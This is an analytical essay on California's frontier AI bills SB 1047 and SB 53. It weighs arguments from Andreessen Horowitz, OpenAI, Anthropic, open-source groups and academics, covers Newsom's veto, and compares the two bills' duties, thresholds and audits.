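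The firm argued that the bill would hurt California's economy, citing companies that had moved their headquarters or built large sites elsewhere, among them Apple, HP and Tesla. It also noted that San Francisco and San Jose had lost tech jobs in 2023. Wiener said that people had predicted the same exodus over California's data privacy law and that it never came. The firm's examples are weak because all three date from 2020 and 2021 and the firm tied none of them to AI rules. Wiener's comparison is somewhat better, although a privacy law doesn't hold anyone responsible for a disaster.

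The firm also pointed out that Apple and Meta were keeping some AI products out of the European Union. The headline it cited for Apple attributed the company's decision to the EU's "big tech law", which is a competition law, not the AI Act. Neither company was relocating.

The charge of vagueness had two parts. The first was that the bill's definition of artificial intelligence might cover ordinary software. Wiener answered that it followed President Biden's executive order and the EU's definition. Even a broad definition would have mattered little, because a model also had to pass the thresholds before any duty applied. The second was that nobody knew what "reasonable assurance" meant, and here the firm had a point. The phrase was replaced with "reasonable care", a standard that courts apply all the time. Andreessen Horowitz had been less careful in public. As Lovely points out in *Lies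 and deception*, it told people that developers would have to prove their models "can't possibly" be used for hazardous purposes, although the bill said that reasonable assurance did not mean certainty.

Wiener had said that the shutdown duty applied only to models a developer still controlled. The firm disagreed, and the bill's wording gave it some support. The June definition limited the duty to derivatives under the developer's control, but put no such limit on the covered model itself. However, the bill classed even an unmodified copy as a derivative, so a model that someone had downloaded was already outside the duty. The final text adds the missing limit. The firm also warned that hackers could exploit a kill switch, and that a startup could lose a model it relied on if the state had it shut down. The second worry is reasonable, though the attorney general would have had to persuade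 a court first.

Andreessen Horowitz also raised a constitutional objection. Under the Supreme Court's reading of the Commerce Clause, a state may not burden interstate trade out of proportion to the local benefit. The firm called the bill's burdens "tremendous", and it called the benefits "essentially nil" because federal law already bans weapons of mass destruction, bioweapons and large cyberattacks. Wiener had not addressed the Commerce Clause. He had argued that companies' voluntary promises to test their models could change with new leadership or new competitors, and that the firm had offered no other way to reduce the risk.

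Existing criminal law punishes the attacker, while SB 1047 was aimed at a company whose carelessness had made the attack possible. The threat of prison may also do little to deter someone planning mass murder. Whether the bill had no benefit therefore depends on how likely such an attack is and whether precautions by developers would help prevent it. Anyone who thinks both are plausible will reject the way the firm weighed the bill's benefit, so this part of the constitutional case largely restated, in legal terms, the argument that the risks were speculative.

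The firm finished by complaining that the bill favoured closed models over open ones, as many open-source developers did too.

### Could a company escape by leaving?

Andreessen Horowitz based its prediction that companies would leave on the claim that the bill would not govern developers outside California. The firm wrote that the bill had no link to the state, so developers could "avoid its burdens by moving out of state". Wiener disagreed, saying that the bill applied to any developer doing business in California.

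Neither description of the bill was accurate. The firm was right that the bill the California Legislature passed had no clause about doing business in the state, but it drew the wrong conclusion from the omission. The bill defined a developer as a person who trains a covered model, without limiting where the training takes place. Leaving out a geographical limit makes a law's wording broader, so a court would have to narrow it. The firm relied on the presumption that a state's laws govern only what happens within its borders. A company training a model in Texas could have used that presumption to challenge the duties that applied before training, such as writing the protocol.

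Other duties apply when a developer makes a model available for use. A Texas company that sells access to Californians does that in California, and states routinely regulate goods sold within their borders. The firm supported its constitutional argument with a 2023 Supreme Court case that let stand a California law setting housing standards for pigs whose meat is sold in the state, although most of the farms were elsewhere.

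A company could not have escaped SB 1047 just by moving its offices out of California. It would also have had to stop selling to Californians, which it could do without moving. The European examples fit this pattern, since European rules applied to Apple and Meta even though both have their headquarters in California. The relocation argument works only for a developer that never offers its model to Californians, such as one that uses it only in-house. Wiener never added the one sentence to the bill that could have settled most of the question.

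### OpenAI's objection to a state law

OpenAI (2024), writing on 21 August after the amendments, made a different case. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, argued that chemical, biological and nuclear risks are matters of national security, that federal agencies have the expertise to handle them, and that states competing for the same few specialists would spread that expertise too thin. He also argued that a patchwork of state laws would weaken the United States against China. He hardly discussed the bill's duties. Kwon added that the bill would lead "world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state", but the only evidence he gave was a similar warning from Representative Zoe Lofgren.

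OpenAI objected to California legislating on frontier AI at all, so no amendment could have satisfied it. Andreessen Horowitz's earlier letter pointed to clauses that Wiener could fix, and he fixed several of them.

Wiener replied the same day in a press release, *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024). He said that the letter "doesn't criticize a single provision of the bill". This is nearly true. Kwon did object to having the attorney general and a state board oversee the safety protocols, but he never said that a test or a protocol was unreasonable. Wiener took this silence as an admission that the core provisions were "reasonable and implementable". The inference is weak, because a company that rejects a state law on principle has no need to go through its clauses.

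Wiener agreed that Congress would ideally act, but he doubted that it would. California had passed its privacy law for the same reason, and without it Californians would have had no such protection. He also cited endorsements from Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, and Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defense. The bill addressed part of OpenAI's worry about fragmentation. It would not have applied where federal law preempted it, and it required the state's guidance to be consistent with guidance from the federal AI Safety Institute and the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

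OpenAI named three federal bills that it supported as an alternative to SB 1047. It said they would give the AI Safety Institute a basis in law, widen access to research computing and train workers. None of these measures would have required OpenAI to test a model. Its preference for federal regulation was consistent with its position in 2023, when its chief executive asked the Senate for a federal licensing agency, but its letter on SB 1047 did not repeat that request.

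### Meta, Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk

The largest companies opposed the bill too. CalMatters quoted a June letter in which Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, told Wiener that the bill would "deter AI innovation in California" when the state should be encouraging it. Meta, the biggest American publisher of open-weight models, argued that developers would stop releasing them for fear of being blamed for how other people used them. Google wrote that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for developing and deploying AI. Microsoft also sent legislators a long letter. CalMatters noted that all three companies said little about protecting whistleblowers, even though legislators had strengthened that part of the bill in June.

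Google's claim is hard to take literally, because the EU had just adopted binding duties with a compute threshold ten times lower. SB 1047 was stricter in some respects, especially its audits and shutdown requirement, but it did not cover models below its thresholds or harms short of a catastrophe.

Elon Musk broke with the other company heads in late August, when he said that California should probably pass the bill. He said this although his own company, xAI, was building frontier models and would have had to comply. In 2023 he had signed the open letter that called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4.

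### Anthropic's two letters

Anthropic (2024) was the only frontier developer that tried to rewrite the bill in detail. On 23 July it told the Assembly Appropriations Committee that it did not support the current text but would if the committee made a long list of changes. It accepted the bill's premise, writing that companies lack adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks, but it objected to enforcement before any harm had occurred. It argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked, and said that its own safety policy had turned out to be full of ambiguities when it first applied the policy to a product. It argued that a state agency that had never built a frontier model might well require the wrong precautions.

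Anthropic proposed deterrence instead. A developer would have to publish and follow a protocol, but could decide what it contained. The state could act before any harm only if the developer had no protocol, failed to carry it out, lied about it or created an imminent catastrophic risk. After a catastrophe, a court would consider how good the protocol had been when deciding whether the developer was liable.

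Suppose a developer's protocol includes no test for whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. Under the July text, the attorney general could have sought a penalty immediately. Under Anthropic's plan, a developer that honestly published and followed its poor protocol would have faced no legal action until people died or a catastrophe was imminent. The bill as passed allowed no penalty without harm or an imminent threat, but the yearly auditor would have had to record the failure, and the attorney general could have asked a court to order the developer to correct it.

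Liability deters the largest disasters least, because a company can't pay out more than it is worth. Nor does liability deter a developer at all if the developer is sure that a disaster won't happen. Anthropic presented this second weakness as a merit, writing that sceptics could choose not to guard against risks they didn't believe in, "though they do so at their own peril". But the peril would fall mainly on other people.

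Anthropic got a good part of what it asked for.

| Request | Result in the final bill |
|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Yes, but another agency kept some of its powers |
| Limit pre-harm enforcement | Partly: narrower penalties, but injunctions and audits remained |
| Make the protocol's quality count towards "reasonable care" | Yes |
| Remove perjury | Yes |
| Remove uniform pricing | Yes |
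| Set a fine-tuning threshold of $10 million or 10 percent of the original cost, whichever is greater | Partly: $10 million only |
| Replace deletion of a model's weights as a remedy with secure storage | Partly: the bill stopped naming deletion as a remedy |
| Drop the customer checks for computing providers | No |
| Allow 15 days to report incidents, up from 72 hours | No |
| Remove the catch-all category of critical harm | No |
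| Restrict whistleblower protection to direct employees and to breaches of the protocol | No |

SB 53 later adopted the 15-day limit.

On 21 August, the day OpenAI declared its opposition, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Newsom. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the amended bill as "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill" and judged that "its benefits likely outweigh its costs", though he said the company was not certain of this. He stopped short of endorsing the bill and still worried that the state would use injunctions or its new rules for auditors to dictate safety practices. Anthropic had warned in July that it might not support a bill that met only some of its requests, so its position changed mainly because the bill had been amended.

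Amodei also conceded OpenAI's main premise, that the federal government might in theory be best placed to handle national security risks. But he expected serious misuse to become possible in as little as one to three years, and did not think Congress would act in time. The two companies disagreed more about whether California should wait for Congress than about who should regulate.

A week later the Assembly passed the bill by 49 votes to 15, according to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office. The Senate gave final approval the next day, and Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

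## SB 1047 in California, 2024: open-source developers, academics and safety groups

Nonprofits, university researchers and members of Congress joined Meta in warning that SB 1047 would stop developers from publishing model weights. They argued that a developer can't shut down a copy that someone else has downloaded, or foresee how people will modify it. If the law made developers responsible for both, they said, developers would stop publishing weights, and the startups and academics who depend on open models would lose access to them. Wiener's amendments addressed the shutdown objection almost completely but only partly addressed the one about modification.

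### Shutting down copies that other people hold

As first written, the bill's shutdown requirement was a real problem for open models. Developers had to be able to halt a covered model and every derivative of it. In May 2024 the AI Alliance, a group of companies and universities that includes IBM and Meta, objected in *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* that developers lose control of a model once others download it. Accountable AI supported the bill in its newsletter article *SB 1047*, but agreed that the original wording was incompatible with open models. The Alliance also expected few models, if any, to qualify for the exemption for models judged safe before training, because a developer had to count any hazardous capability that outside experts could bring out by modifying the model.

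The Alliance asked Wiener to limit developers' duties to models they controlled. He did so for shutdown, and by June the duty no longer applied to a copy on someone else's computer. The "kill switch" remained a favourite target all the same. On 6 August the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li (2024), in an essay for *Fortune*, wrote that it would "devastate the open-source community", because people would hesitate to build on programs that someone might delete. Gary Marcus, in *Dear Fei-Fei*, and Yoshua Bengio (2024), in *California’s AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, replied that the requirement didn't apply to copies outside the developer's control, and they were right. Yet even when the bill was on Newsom's desk, the law professor Mark Lemley was still describing an "off switch" as a problem for open-source companies, in Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe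 Coming?*

Under the amended bill, a shutdown could still have hurt a startup that rented access to a model on the developer's servers, but not one running a downloaded copy. This would have given businesses one reason to prefer open models.

### Answering for other people's changes

Modification of a model by others was harder to deal with. Mozilla (2024), the maker of the Firefox browser, wrote to Wiener on 8 August with EleutherAI and Hugging Face, which had both lobbied over open models in Brussels. They supported the bill's goals and praised its plan for a public computing cluster. But they objected that no developer could responsibly certify what others would do with its model, just as the maker of a word processor can't promise that nobody will use it to write a ransom note. They were especially worried that developers would have to identify tests showing that derivative models were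 safe.

A week later Wiener replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" and let developers record their tests as they went. The final text also dropped a definition of open-source models that the three groups had called too narrow. After the legislature passed the bill, Mozilla still warned, with some reason, of serious harm to open source. The final text, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), required developers to take reasonable care that neither the original model nor its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Unlike the shutdown duty, this duty had no exception for copies outside the developer's control.

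*A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*, a July article by the journalist Timothy B. Lee in Understanding AI, explains why SB 1047 could worry Meta's lawyers. Fine-tuning can easily remove the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests, and Meta probably can't stop people from doing it.

A developer would not have had to predict every modification, though. Before release, it could remove the safeguards itself and test whether the stripped model gave real help with a weapon or a cyberattack. The bill required safety protocols to describe how testing accounted for such modifications. If the stripped model couldn't do much harm, the developer could publish it with little legal risk. Techniques invented after release are harder to handle, since the developer can't test for them in advance or take the weights back.

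Wiener added the $10 million threshold to settle when a person who fine-tunes a model becomes its developer. The test also had a compute threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations, which would have cost about $30 million based on Lee's estimate of roughly $100 million for 10^26 operations.

| Cost of fine-tuning a downloaded covered model | Result under the final text, read literally |
|---|---|
| Up to $10 million | Neither a new covered model nor a derivative |
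| $10 million to about $30 million | A derivative, for which the original developer keeps some duties |
| More than about $30 million | A new covered model, whose developer is whoever fine-tuned it |

The first row is probably a drafting error, because removing a model's safeguards is cheap and other clauses required developers to test for it. The original developer might have been responsible anyway because its model had "materially enabled" the harm, but a court would have had to decide. The threshold clearly protected university labs and startups that did their own cheap fine-tuning.

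### Would developers have stopped publishing?

The bill would not have covered any open model available in the summer of 2024. The most powerful was the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, which took 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, less than half the threshold. The prediction was therefore about later models, which Lee thought cautious lawyers would advise Meta not to release, partly because it was unclear whether a developer could weigh a model's benefits against its risks. For example, a model that helps people attack computer systems may help others defend them even more. He compared the bill to a law requiring truck makers to certify that nobody would turn a truck into a bomb.

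That comparison suits the July text better than the final one. Courts judging reasonable care commonly weigh benefits against risks, and they don't expect certainty. But Lee's point about lawyers still applies after the amendments, because a company may hold back a model it would probably be allowed to release. The policy analyst Dean Ball, in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, saw another reason for caution in the amended bill's requirement that developers tell the attorney general each year how their safety protocols might prove insufficient. He argued that for an open model, this would amount to a written admission that it was less secure than a closed one, and that someone would eventually use the admission against the developer.

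Other critics went much further. A coalition letter published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the bill "a gradual legislated phasing out" of open models near the frontier. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, warned that "Meta will be fine, but AI start-ups will just die" (The Nation, 2024). But startups could have kept using every existing open model and any future one below the threshold.

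Supporters did not really deny that the bill might stop some releases. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz told Lee that if it did, that was a sign the developers "should have been stopped". In September, *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics* (Russell, Yu, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) argued that liability would prevent a release only if the developer itself believed the risk of catastrophe was too high. This argument is at best incomplete, because a company that publishes its weights takes on the legal risk while most of the benefit goes to people who use the model for free. The company could therefore hold back a model that would have done more good than harm.

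The signatories were more persuasive about irreversibility. Many of them worked with open models daily, yet they accepted that some future models might be too dangerous to publish, just as researchers in other fields sometimes conclude that a project's risks outweigh its benefits. They also had a good reply to people who wanted to regulate only applications, asking what the "application" is when a criminal uses a model to do massive damage.

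### What the academics disagreed about

Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on deep learning. Hinton and Bengio supported SB 1047 and LeCun opposed it, so neither side could claim that the experts all agreed with it. LeCun signed the petition *Please Veto Senate Bill 1047* (Stoica, Gonzalez, Zaharia and colleagues, 2024), which lists him only as a professor at New York University. Three Berkeley computer scientists head its 228 signatories, many of whom were startup founders. One of the three, Joseph Gonzalez, wrote that the bill would kill the open development that AI research depends on, including research on safety.

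Some of the disagreement was about what the bill said, and reading it settles much of that. Li wrote that the original developer would be liable when someone misused its model, but the bill made the developer liable only if it had also failed in one of its own duties. She also warned that the bill would cover universities if public investment let them build larger models, which was true only for those that spent more than $100 million on computing for a single model.

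Former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi cited Li's essay prominently, as did members of Congress in a letter, according to Garrison Lovely in *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy*. None of them mentioned that Li had founded an AI startup backed by Andreessen Horowitz. Fortune (2024) reported that the company, World Labs, had raised $230 million. A note beneath Bengio's reply discloses that Wiener's office facilitated it.

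The two sides disagreed more deeply about evidence. Researchers and students from seven University of California campuses, Stanford and the University of Southern California signed a statement against the bill. They called its benefits "questionable, unscientific, and hypothetical" and objected to the "unscientific nature" of forecasting AI risks and assessing models' capabilities. CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, also opposed the bill and quoted the statement at length. Andrew Ng, a machine-learning pioneer who founded DeepLearning.AI, complained of fear-mongering about "hypothetical harms". He wanted governments to fund research into what the harms might be and then regulate the harmful applications.

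On 7 August, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) told Newsom and the legislature's leaders in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* that catastrophic risks were "probable and significant enough" to require testing and precautions. They admitted that the nature and timing of these risks were uncertain, and they cited no test result, relying on their standing as people who understood the systems. But the Californian researchers had no evidence of safety either, and nobody can give an assurance that the next model is safe if AI risks can't be forecast and a model's capabilities can't be measured.

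### The burden of proof

Much therefore depended on who had the burden of proof. Bengio and colleagues wanted AI treated more like aircraft and medicines, whose makers have to show that their products are safe. They added that if the risks were science fiction, companies should have no objection to being held accountable for them. That is a fair point about penalties, which would never apply if the disaster never came, but not about audits, protocols and legal advice, which a developer has to pay for whether or not the risk is real.

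Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, put the burden of proof on the bill's supporters. She wrote to Wiener that AI safety science was "still in its infancy" and that developers had no standardised tests for whether a model could cause critical harm (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). Meta had made the same complaint in June, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Lofgren wanted legislators to focus on "demonstrable" risks such as discrimination, deepfakes and lost jobs. She also cited a new federal report that recommended the government monitor open models but not yet restrict them.

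In *Big Tech Is Very Afraid of a Very Modest AI Safety Bill*, Lawrence Lessig (2024) replied to a letter from several members of Congress that made many of the same points. Lessig is a Harvard law professor and a supporter of openness who co-founded Creative Commons. He wrote that rejecting the bill for ignoring deepfakes was like rejecting a wildfire bill for ignoring floods, and pointed out that California legislators had introduced more than 50 AI bills that year, many about the harms the members had listed.

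Lessig also rejected Lofgren's complaint that the bill made developers "adhere to" federal guidance that did not exist, because the bill only told them to consider such guidance. But the earlier version that Accountable AI analysed still required developers to follow "all covered guidance", so Lofgren may well have been right when she first made the complaint. Lessig himself overstated his case when he wrote that nothing in the bill would restrict access to open models, because it prohibited the release of any covered model, open or closed, that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

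Ball gave the clearest statement of the sceptical position. He conceded that if frontier models became as dangerous as supporters feared, the amended bill would be among the gentlest ways of dealing with them, but he didn't think that was the situation in 2024. Policy should "react to known facts", he wrote, and Hinton's opinion was some evidence, but not nearly enough. He asked readers to imagine a law in 1984 that made computer manufacturers responsible for any major harm done with a computer. Software had flourished, he argued, because people could release it without permission and disclaim liability for it, so anyone who wanted to weaken those freedoms should have to provide strong proof that this was necessary.

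Ball promised to change his mind if the evidence changed. But much of that evidence would have to come from developers' tests of their own unreleased models, and in 2024 only voluntary promises and an executive order covered those tests. Someone could share all of Ball's doubts about catastrophe and still want a law that made developers test their models and publish the results. His argument is much stronger against the bill's liability rules and limits on release than against its requirements for testing and disclosure.

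### The sponsors, the employees and the polls

The bill's three sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the youth group Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action. They presented it as a way to hold companies to promises they had already made. At a summit in Seoul that May, leading developers had pledged to define what level of risk would be intolerable and not to release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. Dan Hendrycks, who led the Action Fund, said that companies were already testing their models to comply with President Biden's executive order, but that "some future administration" could rescind it (Goldman, 2024, *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*). Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

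Critics often attacked the sponsors' beliefs as well as their bill. Garry Tan, Y Combinator's chief executive, dismissed a list of the bill's supporters as "EA just doing EA things", referring to effective altruism, a movement that has funded a lot of work on AI risk. Hendrycks thought there was an 80 percent chance that powerful AI would pose an existential risk in the coming years, and his views explain why the bill concentrated on catastrophes. But a voter could support the bill without sharing those views, because critical harm would have included events far short of extinction, such as a cyberattack that did $500 million of damage to a power grid.

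Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Action Fund, told GovTech that a company which imposed such a severe risk on the public without good justification "should be prepared to take responsibility for the consequences". Meta answered that the person who misused the model had imposed the risk. The final bill was closer to Calvin's view, although it held developers responsible only for their own carelessness.

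On 9 September more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies published a statement supporting the bill. They wrote that the most powerful models "may soon pose severe risks", such as wider access to biological weapons, and that it was "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test for these. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) lists signatories including Hinton, formerly of Google; Jan Leike, who had co-led a safety team at OpenAI; and the head of legal affairs at Elon Musk's xAI. Their claim that testing was feasible deserves more weight than their forecast of danger, because some of them had worked on these systems, and it contradicted Meta and Lofgren on a practical question.

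Both sides also cited polls. The sponsors reported that 77 percent of California voters supported the bill, and the AI Policy Institute, a group that favours regulation, found majority support in three polls of its own. The institute asked about a law that would require safety tests and make developers liable for catastrophes if they had not taken appropriate precautions. The California Chamber of Commerce found 28 percent in favour and 46 percent against after telling respondents that the bill would create a new state agency, that small startups could face fines of tens of millions of dollars, and that companies might leave and take jobs with them.

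The Chamber's wording was worse, because the bill's cost thresholds excluded nearly all small startups. But the Institute's question mentioned no drawbacks, and few people oppose safety tests. Most respondents had probably never heard of SB 1047 and were reacting to the few sentences they had just read. The polls are decent evidence that Californians liked the idea of testing and liability, but not of how much innovation they would have given up for it.

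### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his message to the Senate, Newsom (2024) argued mainly that a model's size is a poor guide to its danger. He wrote that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be "equally or even more dangerous". He also objected that the bill took no account of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

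In his veto message, Governor Gavin Newsom did not mention open models, a major subject of the campaign. He disagreed with opponents who saw no problem to solve and with those who thought California had no role in regulating national security risks. He wrote that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting and that safety protocols "must be adopted". He added that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing, but that it had to be based on evidence.

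Newsom objected mainly that the bill covered too little, whereas most opponents had complained that it covered too much. Li called the threshold arbitrary because universities might one day cross it. Todd O'Boyle of Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, wrote under the veto petition that the bill regulated "model development instead of the bad actors". R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* objected that some of the bill's requirements went beyond even the EU's.

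To address that complaint, a legislator would have to regulate small models as well, presumably by testing what they can do. Wiener's original bill partly did this with a clause covering models of similar performance, but he removed it after critics warned that it would cover more and more developers as the technology improved. Newsom was therefore criticizing the bill for a gap that its opponents had wanted. His point about high-risk settings could also imply wider regulation, since a law based on how people use AI would apply to thousands of businesses that have never trained a model.

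Newsom was right that compute is only a proxy for risk, but that is a reason to cover dangerous small models too, and a weak reason to exempt the largest ones. His objection that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting fits catastrophic risks badly, because someone who wants help with a pathogen can ask an ordinary chatbot, which nobody would class as high-risk. He also wrote that the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system, but its duties came with the model and didn't multiply with each use. In a line-by-line commentary on the veto message, Zvi Mowshowitz noted that most of those standards amounted to having a safety policy, disclosing it and following it.

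Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action did not think Newsom's veto message gave the real reason. In a press release published by the California State Senate, she said the veto demonstrated the "enduring power and influence" of the technology industry. The message can't settle whether she was right, because a governor who had given in to lobbying would be unlikely to say so. Newsom promised to work with the legislature on another approach and asked a group of researchers co-led by Fei-Fei Li to help design it.

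## SB 53 in California, 2025

The researchers whom Newsom asked for advice took nine months to finish their report. They published a draft in March 2025 and the final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, on 17 June. Three weeks later, Scott Wiener rewrote his small bill, SB 53, to put their recommendations into law.

### The expert report

Fei-Fei Li led the group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of Berkeley's computing college. People from both sides of the SB 1047 fight worked with them. Joseph Gonzalez, who had helped lead the petition for a veto, was a senior adviser. Yoshua Bengio and Lawrence Lessig, who had supported SB 1047, reviewed the draft, as did Ion Stoica, whose name came first on the petition. Their review did not imply endorsement, and the group took no position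 on any bill.

The group called its approach "trust but verify". It reasoned that companies know the most about their own models, so the state should require them to publish what they test for and what they find. To help outsiders check this information, the group recommended third-party evaluations, legal protection for whistleblowers, and a system for reporting incidents after release.

Many opponents of SB 1047 had wanted legislators to wait for evidence of harm. Li and her colleagues replied that evidence includes simulations, adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and the history of other industries, as well as harm that has already happened. They took this broader view because nobody yet knows how to evaluate AI models rigorously, so policymakers have nothing like a drug trial to rely on. Where the answer was still unclear, they favoured policies that would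 produce more evidence.

This is a good reply to the speculative-risk argument, at least for disclosure rules. Requiring companies to publish test results is useful even if the danger turns out to be small, because the results will show that. The reply is a much weaker case for expensive precautions, and the group acknowledged that experts disagree about how likely severe harm is. The group also pointed to tobacco companies, which hid what they knew about cancer, and to energy companies, whose internal simulations predicted climate damage. These examples show the harm secrecy can do, but not how often early alarm is justified.

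The group's most direct evidence came from the developers. As the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recounted in July, Google had reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro passed an early-warning threshold for helping with cyberattacks. OpenAI had written in April that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. These reports were closer to the known facts that Dean Ball had asked for in 2024 instead of expert opinion, and the public knew about them only because the companies had chosen to publish them.

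Both sides then used the report to argue their case. The Secure AI Project, a sponsor of SB 53, and its allies matched four parts of the bill to four of the report's recommendations. The California Chamber of Commerce and allied trade associations objected that the bill departed from the report. They quoted its advice to ask whether a model adds to the risks people already face from older technology such as search engines, and its view that compute thresholds work best as a first filter. Both sides quoted selectively, since the Chamber's letter left out the case for third-party assessment and the sponsors' letter left out the doubts about compute thresholds.

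Still, the Chamber's argument had changed since 2024, when it quoted researchers who called SB 1047's benefits "hypothetical". In July 2025 it objected that SB 53 ignored "the very real risks posed by small but malicious models". That objection made it hard for the Chamber to also claim that there was nothing to regulate, although in the same letter it still asked legislators to focus on "actual risks and harms".

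### What survived from SB 1047

The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), keeps SB 1047's compute threshold and focus on catastrophes but drops most of the measures SB 1047 would have required developers to take to address them.

| Subject | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut down copies they control | No duty |
| Preventing harm | Reasonable care, and no release at unreasonable risk | No duty |
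| Safety document | Protocol in place before training | Published framework, from large developers only |
| New models | Risk assessment and test records before release | Transparency report, with risk summaries from large developers |
| Audits | Yearly from 2026 | None |
| Incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Computing providers | Must check large customers | No duty |
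| Updating the thresholds | State regulation | Yearly advice to the legislature |
| Penalties | Up to 10 percent of the cost of training compute, then 30 percent, after harm or an imminent threat | Up to $1 million per violation, with no harm needed |
| Public computing cluster | Planned | Planned |

The loss of the duty of care matters most. Suppose a large company learns from testing that a new model gives real help with a nerve agent, and releases it anyway. SB 1047 would probably have made the release illegal, and the attorney general could have asked a court to stop it. Under SB 53, the release is legal as long as the company follows its own framework and describes the results honestly. Gluck also notes in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that SB 53 does not ban releasing dangerous models.

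SB 53 goes further than SB 1047 in a few places. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from models they use in-house, normally every three months. SB 1047 had no such regular report. Members of the public can also report incidents. The state can fine a company for a missing document before anybody is hurt, which the August 2024 amendments to SB 1047 had ruled out. However, the fines are small. For a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, the maximum for one violation is 0.2 percent of annual revenue.

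### The audit requirement

SB 53 began as a bill about whistleblowers and the computing cluster, and the Senate passed that version 37 to 0 in May. On 8 July, Wiener added requirements for safety documents and incident reports, but no audit requirement. Eight days later, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed adding one, and Wiener accepted.

From 2030, each large developer would have had to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it had substantially followed its own protocol. The auditor would also have had to note any passages too unclear for an outsider to tell. This mattered because developers write their own protocols, and a vague promise such as "appropriate safeguards" is hard to break. The attorney general would have received a short summary, and the company would have kept the full report.

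The committee compared a system without outside checks to students grading their own exams. It recognised that few auditors were qualified, a point people had also raised about the group's draft, and chose 2030 to give the market time to grow. It also hoped the requirement would create demand for auditors.

The amendments of 5 September removed the audit requirement. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed this first among changes made "to address opposition concerns", but didn't say who had objected or why. The Chamber's July letter doesn't explain the removal, since it responded to a version that had no audit requirement. The shortage of auditors is a weak explanation, because the requirement already had a four-year delay. But a later legislature could have repealed it before it took effect, so supporters may not have given up much.

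SB 53 still requires a large developer to describe its approach to using third parties for outside checks and to say how far they were involved in assessing each new model, but it doesn't require the developer to hire any. The state therefore has to rely mostly on employees to learn that a company has broken its own rules, which is why the law carries out the "trust" half of the report's slogan much better than the "verify" half.

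### Three firms under the two bills

The startup argument looks very different under the new thresholds. Three hypothetical firms illustrate this. The first is a startup that has raised $150 million, downloads a frontier model and spends $35 million fine-tuning it, using 3.5 × 10^25 operations. The second is a laboratory with rich investors but only $20 million in yearly revenue. It spends $200 million on computing to train its own model with 2 × 10^26 operations. The third trains an identical model and had $2 billion in revenue last year.

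| Firm | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Startup with $150 million raised | All of a developer's duties | None |
| Laboratory with $20 million in revenue | All of a developer's duties | Basic transparency report, incident reports, whistleblower protection, no misleading statements about catastrophic risk |
| Company with $2 billion in revenue | All of a developer's duties | The same, plus a safety framework, risk summaries, reports on in-house use and an anonymous channel for staff |

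Most startups would have had no duties under either bill, because they rent someone else's model or fine-tune one cheaply. SB 1047 would have covered this startup because it passed both fine-tuning thresholds, 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million. SB 53 has no separate threshold for fine-tuning. On the most natural reading, a firm is a frontier developer only if it uses, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations itself.

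Andreessen Horowitz had complained in 2024 that many startups had raised more than $100 million. The amount a firm has raised doesn't matter under SB 53, whose main duties apply only to firms that train frontier models and earn more than $500 million a year. Most people wouldn't call such a firm a startup. Startups could still suffer indirectly if the law made large developers hold models back, but SB 53 doesn't prohibit any release.

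The laboratory's model is exactly as dangerous as the third firm's, yet its transparency report needs to contain only items such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and a way to contact the company. The state can't fine the laboratory even if it fails to report a serious incident, because the law's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers. An employee could still sue over retaliation.

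Legislators changed how the bill treated firms like this twice in two months. The text of 8 July covered every developer above the compute threshold. A week later the committee added a $100 million revenue test, which would have exempted the laboratory entirely. The September amendments raised the figure but created the lighter set of duties. The test uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a laboratory that earned $300 million in 2026 and $3 billion in 2027 would not have to publish a safety framework until 2028.

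So the amendments largely answered the startup argument, but only by sparing laboratories like this one most of the law's duties.

### Anthropic and OpenAI
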